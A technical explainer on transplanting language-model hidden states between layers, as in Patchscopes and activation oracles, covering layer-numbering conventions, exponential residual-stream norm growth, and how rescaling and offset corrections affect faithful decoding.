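# Choosing Source and Target Layers, and Correcting Norm Mismatch, When Transplanting Language Model Activations

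## How a hidden state is moved from one forward pass to another

A language model turns a prompt into a continuation by computing many intermediate vectors, lists of thousands of numbers that people can't interpret by looking at them. Interpretability researchers have found that the model itself can often put one of these vectors into words. They copy the vector from one run of the model and insert it into a second run, whose prompt asks for a description. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) gave the technique its best-known form and a general notation. The description depends on the layer the vector is copied from, the layer where it is inserted, and its length (norm) relative to the vectors that normally occur there.

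### Layers, hidden states and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. A stack of layers then revises these vectors in turn. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, and Qwen3-8B, a newer open model, has 36. One run through the stack is a forward pass, and the vector for one token position after a given layer is a hidden state, or activation. The model multiplies the final layer's hidden state at the last token position by an unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. It picks the next token from these scores, appends it to the text and starts again.

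Each layer has two parts, an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block gathers information only from the current position and earlier ones. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes both in detail. Each block computes an update and adds it to the hidden state rather than overwriting it, so the hidden state at any depth is the sum of the embedding and all the updates so far. This running sum is called the residual stream.

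Modern models are mostly pre-norm transformers: a block normalizes what it reads from the residual stream but adds its output to the stream itself, which stays unnormalized. Write h(0) for the embedding and h(l) for the hidden state after l layers. Then

h(l+1) = h(l) + F_l(Norm(h(l)))

where F_l stands for the attention and feed-forward blocks together. This is shorthand. The feed-forward block normalizes a second time, after the attention update has gone in, and attention also takes in the normalized states of earlier positions. Llama 2 and many other models use a normalization called RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries:

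RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d + ε)

Here d is the number of entries in h, g is a learned vector that rescales each entry separately, ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is negligible, the result equals g ⊙ √d · h/‖h‖, where ‖h‖ is the norm (Euclidean length) of h. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries first and adds a learned offset at the end.

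Multiplying h by ten therefore barely changes the input to F_l, but the update that F_l returns is added to a vector ten times as long. This is why the norm of a transplanted state matters, especially since norms tend to grow with depth.

### One transplant, step by step

The standard example from Ghandeharioun and colleagues uses the sentence "Amazon's former CEO attended Oscars" as the source prompt. The researcher runs the model on this prompt and saves the hidden state at the token "CEO" after a chosen layer, called the source layer. Since each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, this state can hold information about "Amazon's former" but none about the Oscars.

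The second run uses the inspection prompt "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?", in which the question mark is a placeholder. Caciularu and Ghandeharioun (2024) explain in a blog post also titled *Patchscopes* that a model that continues this pattern will repeat whatever word stands in place of the question mark. The model processes the prompt up to a chosen target layer, where the researcher replaces the placeholder's hidden state with the saved one. The run then continues normally, and the model writes "Jeff Bezos".

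In the general notation, four things specify a source: the prompt S, the token position i, the model M and the layer l. Five things specify the intervention: the inspection prompt T, the position i′ of the placeholder, a mapping function f, the model M′ that does the describing, and the target layer l′. The operation itself is one assignment:

state of M′ on T at position i′, layer l′ ← f(state of M on S at position i, layer l)

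The two models may differ. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also used the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model to describe states from the 7-billion-parameter one. More often, M′ and M are the same model and f is the identity, which leaves the vector unchanged. Other choices of f rescale the vector before insertion or pass it through a small trained adapter. The intervention is same-layer patching when l′ equals l and cross-layer patching otherwise. Cross-layer patching is late-to-early when l′ is smaller than l.

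### Every method picks a target layer

The logit lens, one of the oldest tools in the field, is an extreme case of cross-layer patching. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described it in 2020. It takes a hidden state from the middle of a model and applies the final normalization and the unembedding matrix to it directly, skipping the remaining layers. In the notation above, f is the identity and the target layer is the last one, so a state from layer 5 of a 40-layer model is placed where the model normally has only layer-40 states. The inspection prompt has no effect, because no attention remains after that point.

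The tuned lens keeps the same target layer and adds a learned correction. In the version that Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested, linear regression finds the matrix A and offset b that bring A·h(l) + b as close as possible to the same token's final-layer state. Interpretability researchers were already training mappings to correct for mismatched layers before anyone asked a model to describe its hidden states in sentences.

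| Method | Target layer | Mapping f | Inspection prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Last | Identity | Irrelevant |
| Tuned lens | Last | Trained affine map | Irrelevant |
| Future Lens (predicts several tokens ahead) | Same as source | Linear | Fixed text or learned vectors |
| Token identity (next-token tests) | Same as source | Identity | Repeated words, as in the "CEO" example |
| Entity description | Same as source | Identity | Names with short descriptions, then "x" |
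| Attribute extraction | Every layer in turn | Identity | A phrase such as "The largest city in x" |

In the last row's experiment, an answer counted as correct if any target layer produced it, so the score describes the best of many attempts and not any particular pairing. The entity-description experiment exists in two versions. Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted each state at the layer it came from, while *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) used the same inspection prompt but inserted every state at the first layer.

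### What "layer 1" refers to

If h(0) is the embedding, a model with L layers has L+1 hidden states per position. Ferrando and colleagues count this way, as does Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. The library returns the embedding output followed by one entry per layer, so the 12-layer GPT-2 has 13 entries. But the library numbers its layer modules from zero, so the output of module 10 is entry 11. Someone who takes entry 10 from one run and overwrites the output of module 10 in the next accidentally patches across layers.

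GPT-2 applies one more normalization after its final layer, so the last entry could hold the state from before or after that step. A user in the Hugging Face forum thread *Last layer hidden state* could not tell which one the library returns. If it is the state from after, its norm is a poor guide to the norm the residual stream had reached.

Papers also number layers in different ways. Ghandeharioun and colleagues number layers from 1 in the formal definition, but their conference slides show a state inserted "at layer 0". Hussein and colleagues label the first layer's output as layer 0 in their diagrams and count from 1 in their formal appendix. The numbering is most confusing for activation oracles, which are language models fine-tuned to answer questions about hidden states inserted into their prompts. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues insert the state at "layer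 1", but an appendix explains that they count from zero, so the insertion happens after the second layer, at h(2). *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) also uses "layer 1" for oracles with the same recipe. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes the state as going "into the first layer". A reader relying on that phrase alone to reproduce the recipe would probably insert the state one layer too early. This can matter, since Karvonen and colleagues found that the choice between the first and second layer affected results on their largest open model.

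Patching "at" a layer is also ambiguous, because the residual stream can be replaced at several points within the layer. Lecture slides from Heidelberg University call it "pre" before attention, "mid" between attention and the MLP, and "post" after both, so "post" at one layer is the same vector as "pre" at the next. In Patchscopes, patching at layer l′ means replacing that layer's output. Karvonen and colleagues also use "target prompt" for the text the hidden state comes from, whereas Patchscopes uses it for the text that asks for the description.

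Source layers are often given as percentages of depth, which makes models of different sizes easier to compare but involves some rounding. For example, "25%" of the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B is layer 10.

### When a description is faithful

A fluent answer is weak evidence that a transplant worked, because language models produce fluent answers anyway. A decoding is faithful if the description depends on the inserted state and correctly reports the information in it. The pronoun example in the blog post by Caciularu and Ghandeharioun is a nearly clean demonstration of this. The source prompt begins "Patchscopes is robust. It helps interpret", the researchers take the state at "It" after four layers, and the model outputs "Patchscopes". Neither the inspection prompt nor the pronoun alone gives any clue to that word, so the information must have come from the inserted state.

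A patched model often answers from its general associations with an object instead of from the transplanted state. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) took the state of "broccoli" from a sentence that called the broccoli purple and patched it into a placeholder in an inspection prompt, which asked whether the placeholder was green or purple. The model answered green. Across four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the share of answers that matched the source sentence was on average 18.84% lower for objects strongly associated with a color than for objects without such an association. To measure the association, they ran the inspection prompt again with the ordinary word "broccoli" in place of the placeholder. They then subtracted a multiple of the resulting token scores from those of the patched run, which improved performance by up to 33% in relative terms.

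*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) questions the benchmarks used in earlier work. On six attribute-extraction tasks from that work, such as naming a country's currency, Patchscopes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 38% accuracy. The same model reached 64% when given the source text and the question instead of an inserted hidden state. High scores on such tasks therefore do not require information that only a hidden state could supply.

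Their more telling experiment gave the source and describing models different knowledge. They fine-tuned the source model on invented people with invented attributes, then had a model without that training describe its hidden states. Accuracy was zero on all six attributes, both for Patchscopes and for a method that trains the describing model. They then reversed the roles, so that only the describing model had learned the invented facts. A faithful method should score zero here too, because the source model's states can't contain facts it never learned. Patchscopes scored between 24% and 50%. Some of that may be luck, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers and Patchscopes got one attempt for each target layer, but the trained method had a single attempt and still scored between 12% and 45%. The describing model was evidently using the names to retrieve facts from its own training.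 This failure can't be detected when a model describes its own states, because the source and describing models then have the same knowledge.

The result is not always zero, though. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* describes a test with 20 secret words in which the oracle receives hidden states from the model that holds the secret, but none of its text. The oracle's written input is the same for all 20 words, so without using the hidden states it could not tell the words apart. All four oracles beat that baseline.

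Another failure occurs because replacing the placeholder's state at layer 7 leaves its states at layers 1 to 6 untouched, and every token the model generates afterwards can attend to them. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination. Given states from the name "Paris Hilton", Vicuna 13B described rigatoni, then Hilton Hotels, then the right person over the first six layers. From layer 7 onward, it produced phrases like "x is a placeholder". The problem affects only answers longer than one token, because the first token comes directly from the position that received the inserted state.

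A correct answer is hardest to judge when the later layers may have supplied it. In the conference slides, a state from "Cape Town" at layer 3 is inserted into a prompt about latitude and longitude, and the model continues with "South Africa". The source prompt never names the country. Perhaps the first three layers had already added it to the state, or perhaps the state represented little more than "Cape Town" and the layers after insertion added the country. Those later layers also produced coordinates, which lie several hundred kilometers north of the city. The name "Jeff Bezos" in the "CEO" example raises the same doubt.

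Ghandeharioun and colleagues note that cutting the state off from its source prompt prevents any more information from that prompt from entering, but the rest of the forward pass can still enrich the state. A success therefore shows that information "can be decoded" from the state with the help of the later computation, and they add that the attribute need not be *explicitly* encoded there. A failure is even harder to interpret, because the state may carry the fact but the layers after insertion may be unable to use a vector that came from another depth or has the wrong norm.

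## How the length and direction of hidden states change with depth

How well a transplanted state fits its new layer depends first on how much hidden states normally change between layers. In 2023 Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner ran dozens of prompts through the 48-layer GPT-2 XL and recorded the norm of the residual stream at each layer. Between layers 5 and 41 the norm grew by about 4.5% per layer, which compounds to a nearly fivefold increase over those 36 layers.

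They repeated the measurement on smaller GPT-2 models and on the OPT, GPT-Neo and Pythia families. In most of these models, the norm grew exponentially over long stretches of layers. In the smallest GPT-2 models the growth rate rose with depth, and in some models from the research group EleutherAI the norm decreased.

Steady growth is surprising in a pre-norm transformer, because normalization gives every block an input of about the same length. If blocks returned outputs of a fixed size, each would add proportionally less to the residual stream than the one before. In GPT-2 XL, the outputs of both the attention and feed-forward blocks grew along with the residual stream, although the attention outputs fell behind from around layer 30. To explain this growth, Heimersheim and Turner considered that later layers might have larger weights, or that later hidden states might contain more features,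 which could produce a larger output from an input of the same length.

Their tests mostly suggested that the weights cause the growth. An attention head multiplies its input by two matrices in succession, and the norm of the combined matrix grew with depth at about the same rate as the real attention outputs. The researchers also fed random vectors of a fixed length to the feed-forward blocks. Between layers 30 and 43, the outputs grew at the rate seen in real runs, although they were much larger than the real outputs. None of the individual feed-forward weight matrices grew at that rate, but over roughly layers 5 to 20 the share of neurons that switched on increased, even with random inputs.

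They guessed that training produces this growth because it is easier for a layer to overshadow old features than to cancel them. To cancel a feature, a layer has to add its exact negative, but normalization removes information about the feature's length in the residual stream. If each layer instead writes new features 4.5% larger than the previous layer did, a feature that no later layer touches loses half its relative size in about 16 layers.

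### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The growth of the hidden-state norm varies a lot between models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that the norm grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analyzed. The per-layer factors it gives are 1.111, 1.077 and 1.326, respectively. The Qwen3 rate can't hold across all 36 of the model's layers, since it would lengthen a state about 25,000 times. The norm at a particular layer therefore has to be measured directly rather than extrapolated from a rate.

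*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger total increase, with the mean norm in Llama-3.2-1B rising about a hundredfold, from 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at layer 31. But Llama-3.2-1B has only 16 layers. The index may count attention and feed-forward blocks separately, which would give 32 positions numbered 0 to 31. The norm would then grow by about 16% per block, or 35% per layer. Or the numbers may belong to Llama-3.1-8B, which the paper also studies and which has 32 layers, in which case the norm would grow by about 16% per layer. The paper does not explain its index, and the plot it cites for the trend shows how far states lie from their layer's average, not their norm. These two figures are therefore too unreliable to use for setting the length of an inserted vector.

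The norm is also a poor measure of how much each layer contributes. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured the relative update in Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model. The relative update is the norm of what a layer adds divided by the norm of the stream it adds to. The stream grew rapidly, but the layers' outputs grew more slowly. The relative update held fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, especially in attention, and rose again in the last few layers. The measurement used ten grade-school math problems, so the exact profile may differ for other text.

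They suggest that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, holds the later layers back, because a layer with a normalized input needs larger weights to produce a larger output. However, raising the normalization step's learned multipliers (the vector g in the RMSNorm formula) can also increase the block's output, which gets around the penalty. Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, think that these multipliers are the likely source of the large outputs in deep layers. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, examined 16 models from nine families and found that the multipliers generally grow with depth. This fits the GPT-2 XL results too. Heimersheim and Turner merged the multipliers into the weight matrices before measuring them, so some of the weight growth they saw may have been growth in the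 multipliers.

### Why the norm grows at different rates

Suppose a layer adds an update u to a hidden state h. The new squared norm is

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h·u + ‖u‖²

Let r be the relative update, ‖u‖/‖h‖, and let c be the cosine of the angle between u and h. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The norm then changes by the factor

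√(1 + 2rc + r²)

The growth rate depends on both the size and the direction of the updates. Four simple cases show what happens to the norm after n updates:

| Size of each update | At right angles to the stream (c = 0) | Aligned with the stream (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Grows as √n | Grows as n |
| Fixed fraction r of the stream | Grows as (1 + r²)^(n/2) | Grows as (1 + r)^n |

Exponential growth therefore requires updates that get larger as the stream does. Alignment makes growth faster, but aligned updates of a fixed size give only linear growth.

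Liu and colleagues mix up two of these cases. They attribute exponential growth to updates that are approximately aligned with the stream, but they give the growth factor as √(1 + r²), which is correct for updates at right angles to the stream. The factor for aligned updates is 1 + r. If each update is a tenth as long as the stream (r = 0.1), the norm grows by 10% per layer when the updates are aligned and by about 0.5% when they are at right angles.

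Franke and colleagues give a simple argument for the square-root case. If L layers contribute independent random vectors of length 1, the cross terms average to zero and the expected squared norm of the sum is L, so the norm is about √L. The next layer would need an output of about that length to overwrite the hidden state. Training may therefore enlarge the later updates, in which case the square-root rule no longer applies. If every update were as long as the hidden state and at right angles to it, the norm would grow by a factor of √2 at each layer.

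Square-root growth describes untrained models. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tracks the variance of a hidden state's entries, which is proportional to the squared norm if the entries average zero. In a pre-norm transformer at initialization, this variance rises linearly with depth, so the norm rises as the square root of depth. In the paper's 1.5-billion-parameter model, the variance's growth with depth became exponential during the first 6.3 billion training tokens.

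Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, tried multiplying each layer's output by the current norm of the residual stream so that every layer would have the same relative influence. Early in training, the outputs pointed largely along the stream, so the norm grew exponentially from layer to layer. They fixed this by removing the part of each update that was aligned with the stream.

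Trained models fall between the columns of the table. For the stream in GPT-2 XL to grow 4.5% per layer, each layer's update would have to be 30% as long as the stream if it were at right angles to it, but only 4.5% as long if it were aligned with it. Heimersheim and Turner compared the measured output sizes with both extremes and found that uncorrelated updates would have produced far less growth than observed and perfectly aligned ones far more, so the real updates must be partly aligned.

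In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found a cosine near zero at the first layer, then mostly positive for a stretch. It was mostly negative for the rest of the first half, which means that layers were removing part of what was already in the stream. It turned positive again around the middle, where the relative update dropped. The norm can grow even while layers are removing things, as long as r is more than twice the size of the negative cosine. But the negative cosines complicate the idea that models overshadow old features because they can't easily cancel them, since at least some layers of this model seem to do a fair amount of cancelling.

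### First tokens and massive activations

Averages over all token positions can be badly misleading because the first position behaves differently from the rest. Heimersheim and Turner excluded GPT-2 XL's beginning-of-text token from their averages because its norm rose sharply in the early layers and then followed a different curve. The first token can attend only to itself, so if every prompt starts with the same marker, the hidden states at that position are always the same. The layers can then learn the exact length of those states, which makes them easy to cancel.

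Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, report that the norm at the first position peaks at 310 times the usual level in Llama-3.1-8B, as early as layer 2, and at 11 times the usual level in Gemma-3-12B, at layer 7. If one token in a 100-token passage has a norm 310 times that of each of the others, the mean norm is about four times the typical one. Rescaling inserted vectors to that mean would make them about four times too long. Using the median over positions, or leaving the first token out of the mean, avoids this problem.

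A few coordinates usually account for much of this extra length. Interpretability researchers call their values massive activations, and Srivastava and Kanan cite values more than 3,000 times the mean. Once a layer writes such a value, the residual connection carries it forward until a later layer removes it. Kim and colleagues describe massive activations as acting like fixed biases, which suggests that they carry little information about the particular text. When a state has a massive activation, its norm is therefore almost useless for estimating the size of its thousands of other entries.

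### Designs that limit the norm

Not every transformer has a stream that grows exponentially. The original post-norm design normalized the stream itself after every addition, which keeps the norm roughly constant. nGPT goes further and rescales the stream to a length of exactly 1 after every update. Franke and colleagues' anGPT replaces most of those rescalings with fixed multipliers, so the norm stays bounded but not exactly constant.

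Peri-LN is a compromise that normalizes both what a block reads and what it writes. If every normalized output has about the same variance β, then

Var(h after the update) ≈ Var(h) + β

and the norm grows roughly as the square root of depth. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves a looser limit, under which the magnitude of the state grows at most linearly. The two results match the top row of the table above, where updates have a fixed size.

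Kim and colleagues identify Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 as Peri-LN models, which is consistent with the modest 1.5-fold growth in Gemma-2-2B. But the output normalization has learned multipliers, and a layer with large multipliers can still produce a large update. Gemma-3-12B also normalizes block outputs, yet it has an 11-fold first-token spike, so such models can still have outliers.

Figliolia and Millidge's design stores the norm of the residual stream separately from its direction, so that a layer's influence does not depend on the norm. In their comparisons, standard models reached norms up to 120 times larger than this design did.

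Other designs change the running sum itself. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replace it with a weighted average of earlier outputs. *Depth Memory* (2026) writes the input to layer l as

a(l) = α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + α_{l−1}v_{l−1}

where v₀ is the embedding and each other v is the output of an earlier layer. The weights α are positive and sum to 1, so the input can never be longer than the longest vector in the mixture. The weights come from comparing a learned vector with normalized versions of the earlier outputs. A layer therefore can't win a larger weight just by writing a longer vector.

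Storing every earlier output takes a lot of memory, so there is also a block version. Sebastian Raschka's *Attention Residuals* explains that this version keeps ordinary addition inside each block of layers and stores one vector at each boundary. The norm can still grow within a block, but that growth no longer continues across the whole model. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a released model with eight "layers" per block, but it counts attention and feed-forward modules separately, so each block has four layers in the usual sense. Such a model has no single running sum to copy, so a researcher has to specify whether a patch uses a layer's mixed input, its output or the partial sum of its block.

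Hyper-Connections split the residual stream into several parallel streams and learn how to mix them. A later version, Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections, restricts the mixing so that it preserves magnitude.

Srivastava and Kanan disagree that norm growth is a defect. They argue that the growing normalization multipliers encode each layer's depth, much as position encodings encode a token's place in the text. Their design scales down each block's input and scales up its output. At 1.3 billion parameters, the variance of its residual stream was four times that of a standard pre-norm model, yet it reached the standard model's loss with an estimated 3.4 times less training compute. This shows that a model can perform well with an even faster-growing norm, so future models won't necessarily have flatter norms. It doesn't prove that the multipliers in existing models encode depth.

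### How direction changes

A change in direction is harder to correct than a change in length, because no single multiplier can undo it. The two are linked. Suppose everything that later layers add is at right angles to an early state. The cosine between the early state and a later one then equals the ratio of their norms:

cos(early, late) = ‖early‖ / ‖late‖

If the updates were all orthogonal to the early state, a fivefold increase in length would leave a cosine of 0.2 between the early and late states, or an angle of about 78 degrees. If the updates were all aligned with the early state, the same increase would not change the direction. So a researcher can't determine from a norm curve alone how far the direction has moved.

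Direction can also change a good deal while length changes much less. If each of 40 updates is a tenth of the stream's current length and at right angles to everything before it, the norm grows by only 22%, but the state turns by 35 degrees. Rescaling would remove the growth in norm but not the change in direction.

Gahtan and colleagues measured the similarity between layers in 16 models, using 10,000 passages of web text. They averaged the hidden states over each passage and compared layers with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 that is high when two layers arrange the same passages in a similar way. They summarized the results as effective depth, which is 1 divided by the average similarity over all pairs of layers, including each layer paired with itself. That average is about 0.68 for Llama-3.1-8B. Uncorrelated updates of equal size would give about 0.52, because every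 state contains all the earlier updates.

Fifteen of the 16 models had similarities above the level expected for uncorrelated updates. The exception, Gemma-3-12B, also exceeded that level once the researchers normalized each token's state before averaging, so large norms had distorted its score. In Llama-3.1-8B, using only the token after the opening marker raised the average similarity to about 0.87. Similarity was high mainly because updates from different layers were correlated.

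These scores don't show that layers are interchangeable, because CKA ignores rotation. If a layer turned every hidden state by the same 90 degrees, the score would still be 1, although the next layer would receive different values in each coordinate. Gahtan and colleagues report that ordinary cosine similarity gives nearly the same profile across layers, which is some evidence against large rotations. But averaging over passages could hide differences between the states of single tokens, and a transplant usually moves only one token's state. They also cite earlier work that found an almost perfect linear relationship between adjacent layers, with a similarity above 0.99. That score also allows for the best possible rotation, and it dropped substantially when the researchers removed the part that the residual connection copies forward.

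The logit lens gives a more practical test of direction, because its normalization step removes differences in length. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues compared the lens's five most likely tokens with those of the model's final output. The overlap began to rise sharply only around the middle of the model, about where the relative update dropped. Length can't explain the poor match in earlier layers, so either those layers have not yet computed the next token, or they represent it in directions that the final layer does not use.

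The tuned lens uses trained maps to address the second possibility, that features change direction as they pass through the model. When such a map recovers a prediction that the logit lens missed, the information was already in the hidden state, but in a form the last layer could not decode directly. However, a trained map can also learn to predict the usual next token from weak hints, so its success doesn't exactly measure how much the features changed direction.

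## What the architecture implies for a misplaced hidden state

A transplant usually puts a vector of the wrong length and direction at the placeholder. The pre-norm update rule lets us predict a good deal about the effect of the wrong length alone, but much less about the effect of the wrong direction.

### How length affects later updates

Suppose the inserted state s is k times as long as a typical state at the target layer, so k is the norm ratio. The input to the next attention block is Norm(s), which is practically the same whether k is 0.2, 1 or 5. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) states that the forward computation in a pre-norm model depends far more on a state's direction than on its scale.

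The length matters once the block adds its output u to s. Let N be the typical norm at the target layer and r the usual relative update, so that u has length rN. Then the relative update for the inserted state is

‖u‖/‖s‖ = rN/(kN) = r/k

If u is at right angles to s, the state turns by arctan(r/k). Figliolia and Millidge use the same right triangle to calculate rotations in their architecture. They describe the effect of a large norm in standard models as inhibition, because a layer can produce a sizeable update that barely changes the state's direction.

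The feed-forward block of that same layer already reads a different input for each k, because it normalizes s + u, not s alone. Normalization can't restore the usual balance between s and u because it multiplies all earlier contributions at a token by one shared factor, as a lemma in *Rewirable Circuits in Transformers with Loom Attention* (2026) shows. For RMSNorm, that factor is √d divided by the norm of the whole state. If s is five times too long, later blocks receive u at about a fifth of its usual strength.

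The same factor appears in gradients, which measure how much a small change to a state would alter the model's loss. A gradient passed back through a normalization step is inversely proportional to the state's length. McClendon and colleagues tested this by zeroing large coordinates of a state one at a time and multiplying the gradient's norm by the state's root-mean-square size. The product stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. But removing even the largest coordinate changed the state's size by only about 5%, so the test confirms the rule over a narrow range that doesn't extend to a norm ratio of 5.

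Layers normally receive hidden states whose norms vary somewhat. Figliolia and Millidge sorted hidden states from their standard models into 32,000 groups per layer by direction, then compared norms within each group. On average, the 10th percentile was 0.72 to 0.81 times the group's mean norm, and the 90th percentile was 1.21 to 1.30 times the mean. These models were small, with 150 million parameters active per token, but a norm ratio of 0.8 or 1.3 is probably harmless in larger models too.

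### A worked example in GPT-2 XL

Transplants between distant layers go well beyond that range. At the 4.5% growth per layer measured in GPT-2 XL, the typical norm rises by a factor of 1.045³⁵, or about 4.7, between layers 5 and 40. A layer-40 state inserted at layer 5 therefore has a norm ratio of about 4.7, and a layer-5 state inserted at layer 40 has a ratio of about 0.21.

How far each state turns depends on some assumptions:

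- The typical norm keeps growing by 4.5% per layer.
- Every update is at right angles to everything already in the stream, including the inserted state.
- The usual relative update is the same at every layer. To produce 4.5% growth from right-angled updates, it has to be √(1.045² − 1), or about 0.30.
- The layers respond to the inserted state with updates of the usual size.

Measure lengths in units of the typical norm at the target layer. The updates of the next n layers then add a total squared length of 1.045²ⁿ − 1, and the angle θ between the state after n layers and the state as inserted is given by

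tan θ = √(1.045²ⁿ − 1) / k

| State | Norm ratio | Turn after 1 layer | After 8 layers | After 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary state | 1 | 17° | 45° | 50° |
| Layer-40 state inserted at layer 5 | 4.7 | 4° | 12° | 14° |
| Layer-5 state inserted at layer 40 | 0.21 | 55° | 78° | 80° (hypothetical) |

The last entry is hypothetical because GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a state inserted at layer 40 passes through only eight more.

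The oversized state is nearly frozen at first. Ten layers of updates turn it less than a single layer turns an ordinary state. It does not stay frozen for the whole forward pass, though, because later updates grow while the inserted vector does not. Its norm ratio after n layers is

√(1 + (k² − 1)/1.045²ⁿ)

By the time the state reaches layer 40 again, this has dropped from 4.7 to 1.4, and the state has turned by 44 degrees. An ordinary layer-5 state would have turned by 78 degrees over the same layers.

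For the undersized state, by contrast, the first layer's update is 1.4 times as long as the inserted vector. After eight layers, the vector accounts for only 4% of the state's squared length, compared with about half for an ordinary state. The first attention block still reads the vector at full strength, however, and whatever the block copies or computes from it can survive in the updates.

Assuming right-angled updates probably exaggerates all of these angles. Heimersheim and Turner (2023) found in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* that the real updates are partly aligned with the stream, so they can produce the same growth with a relative size below 30%. With right-angled updates of 15%, the first layer would turn the ordinary state by 9 degrees, the oversized one by 2 and the undersized one by 35. The contrast between the three states is therefore more reliable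 than any particular angle.

The relative update also changes with depth in some models. In Llama 3.1 70B it drops sharply near the middle, so an oversized state that reached that point with its direction intact would keep that direction for longer. If a model's hidden-state norm grew only as the square root of depth, moving a state from layer 40 to layer 5 would give a norm ratio of √(40/5), or about 2.8, instead of 4.7.

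### Length, offset and direction

Even a state with exactly the right norm can be wrong for its new layer in two other ways. Write a hidden state as

h = m + d

where m is the average state at that layer and d is the part specific to this token and text. The average differs between layers because the layers' updates don't average to zero. The mean at layer 40 equals the mean at layer 5 plus the average updates of the 35 layers in between.

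A layer-40 state inserted at layer 5 already contains the average updates from the layers in between, and those layers will add them again if they respond as usual. A layer-5 state inserted at layer 40 misses those updates. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) describe the same omission in the logit lens, which skips all the remaining layers, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They suggest that the model may come to rely on the average of the skipped updates as a constant term, so their method adds a learned offset.

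They also measured how much the logit lens distorts the model's overall word frequencies. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The final-layer predictions of Pythia 160M differed from those of the much larger Pythia 12B by 0.0068 bits. A wrong offset would produce a distortion that persists when averaged over many texts, although features that point in the wrong directions could also contribute.

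The remaining mismatch is in the token-specific part d. The same information may lie along different directions at different layers, which Belrose and colleagues call representational drift. They compared the covariance matrices of hidden states across the layers of Pythia 12B. Covariance ignores the average state, and their similarity score also ignores overall scale, so the comparison isolates this mismatch from the other two. Two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4 dominated the results. Without them, matrices from layers farther apart were steadily less similar.

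This drift affects how well a correction trained for one layer works on another. Belrose and colleagues found that corrections usually worked almost as well on nearby layers, but did worse where the covariances were less similar (the rank correlation was −0.78). Corrections also transferred worse from layers with the outlier dimensions to layers without them than in the opposite direction. The number of layers between source and target is therefore not enough to predict how bad a mismatch will be.

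Rescaling a transplanted state corrects only its length, as an invented example shows. Suppose states at the source layer have an average of length 40 and a token-specific part of length 30 at right angles to it, for a norm of 50. At the target layer, these lengths are 8 and 6, for a norm of 10. Suppose also that the two layers' averages are at right angles to each other, and that the token-specific parts point the same way. Dividing the source state by 5 gives it the correct norm, but it still contains 8 units of the source layer's average and none of the target layer's. It is therefore 11.3 units away from the correct state, which is more than the correct state's own length.

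Subtracting the source average and adding the target average fixes the offset but leaves the token-specific part five times too long, so this example needs both corrections. If the token-specific part also pointed in different directions at the two layers, the researcher would need a matrix that changes each direction separately.

Rescaling also can't correct errors in the next attention block that come from the state's offset or direction, because the block's input stays essentially the same. Rescaling only changes how easily later updates can move the state.

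### What the other tokens read

A description longer than one token depends on attention, because the tokens after the placeholder have to pick up the inserted content from its position. They can do so at every later layer. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the Llama architecture, in which each position's state is normalized before attention computes keys and values from it. The keys determine how much attention the position receives, and the values hold the content it passes on. A state therefore doesn't attract extra attention just because its norm is large.

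Its length still affects what the other tokens read, because a state that barely changes direction gives each later layer nearly the same normalized input. Every layer has its own key and value matrices, so the placeholder's keys and values differ between layers, but they carry the same underlying content. This can help with a description if the source state already represents a person's identity, because the answer tokens can attend to it at many layers before later layers replace it.

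An oversized state can also do harm by weakening what layers add to it. Layers often work in steps, with one adding information that another uses. If a layer adds a fact about the person to a state that is 4.7 times too long, later layers receive that fact at about a fifth of its usual strength. An oversized state should therefore work better for conveying what it already contains than for helping the describing model infer something new. Its content may also be in a form that early layers can't use, in which case the placeholder passes useless information to other positions for many layers.

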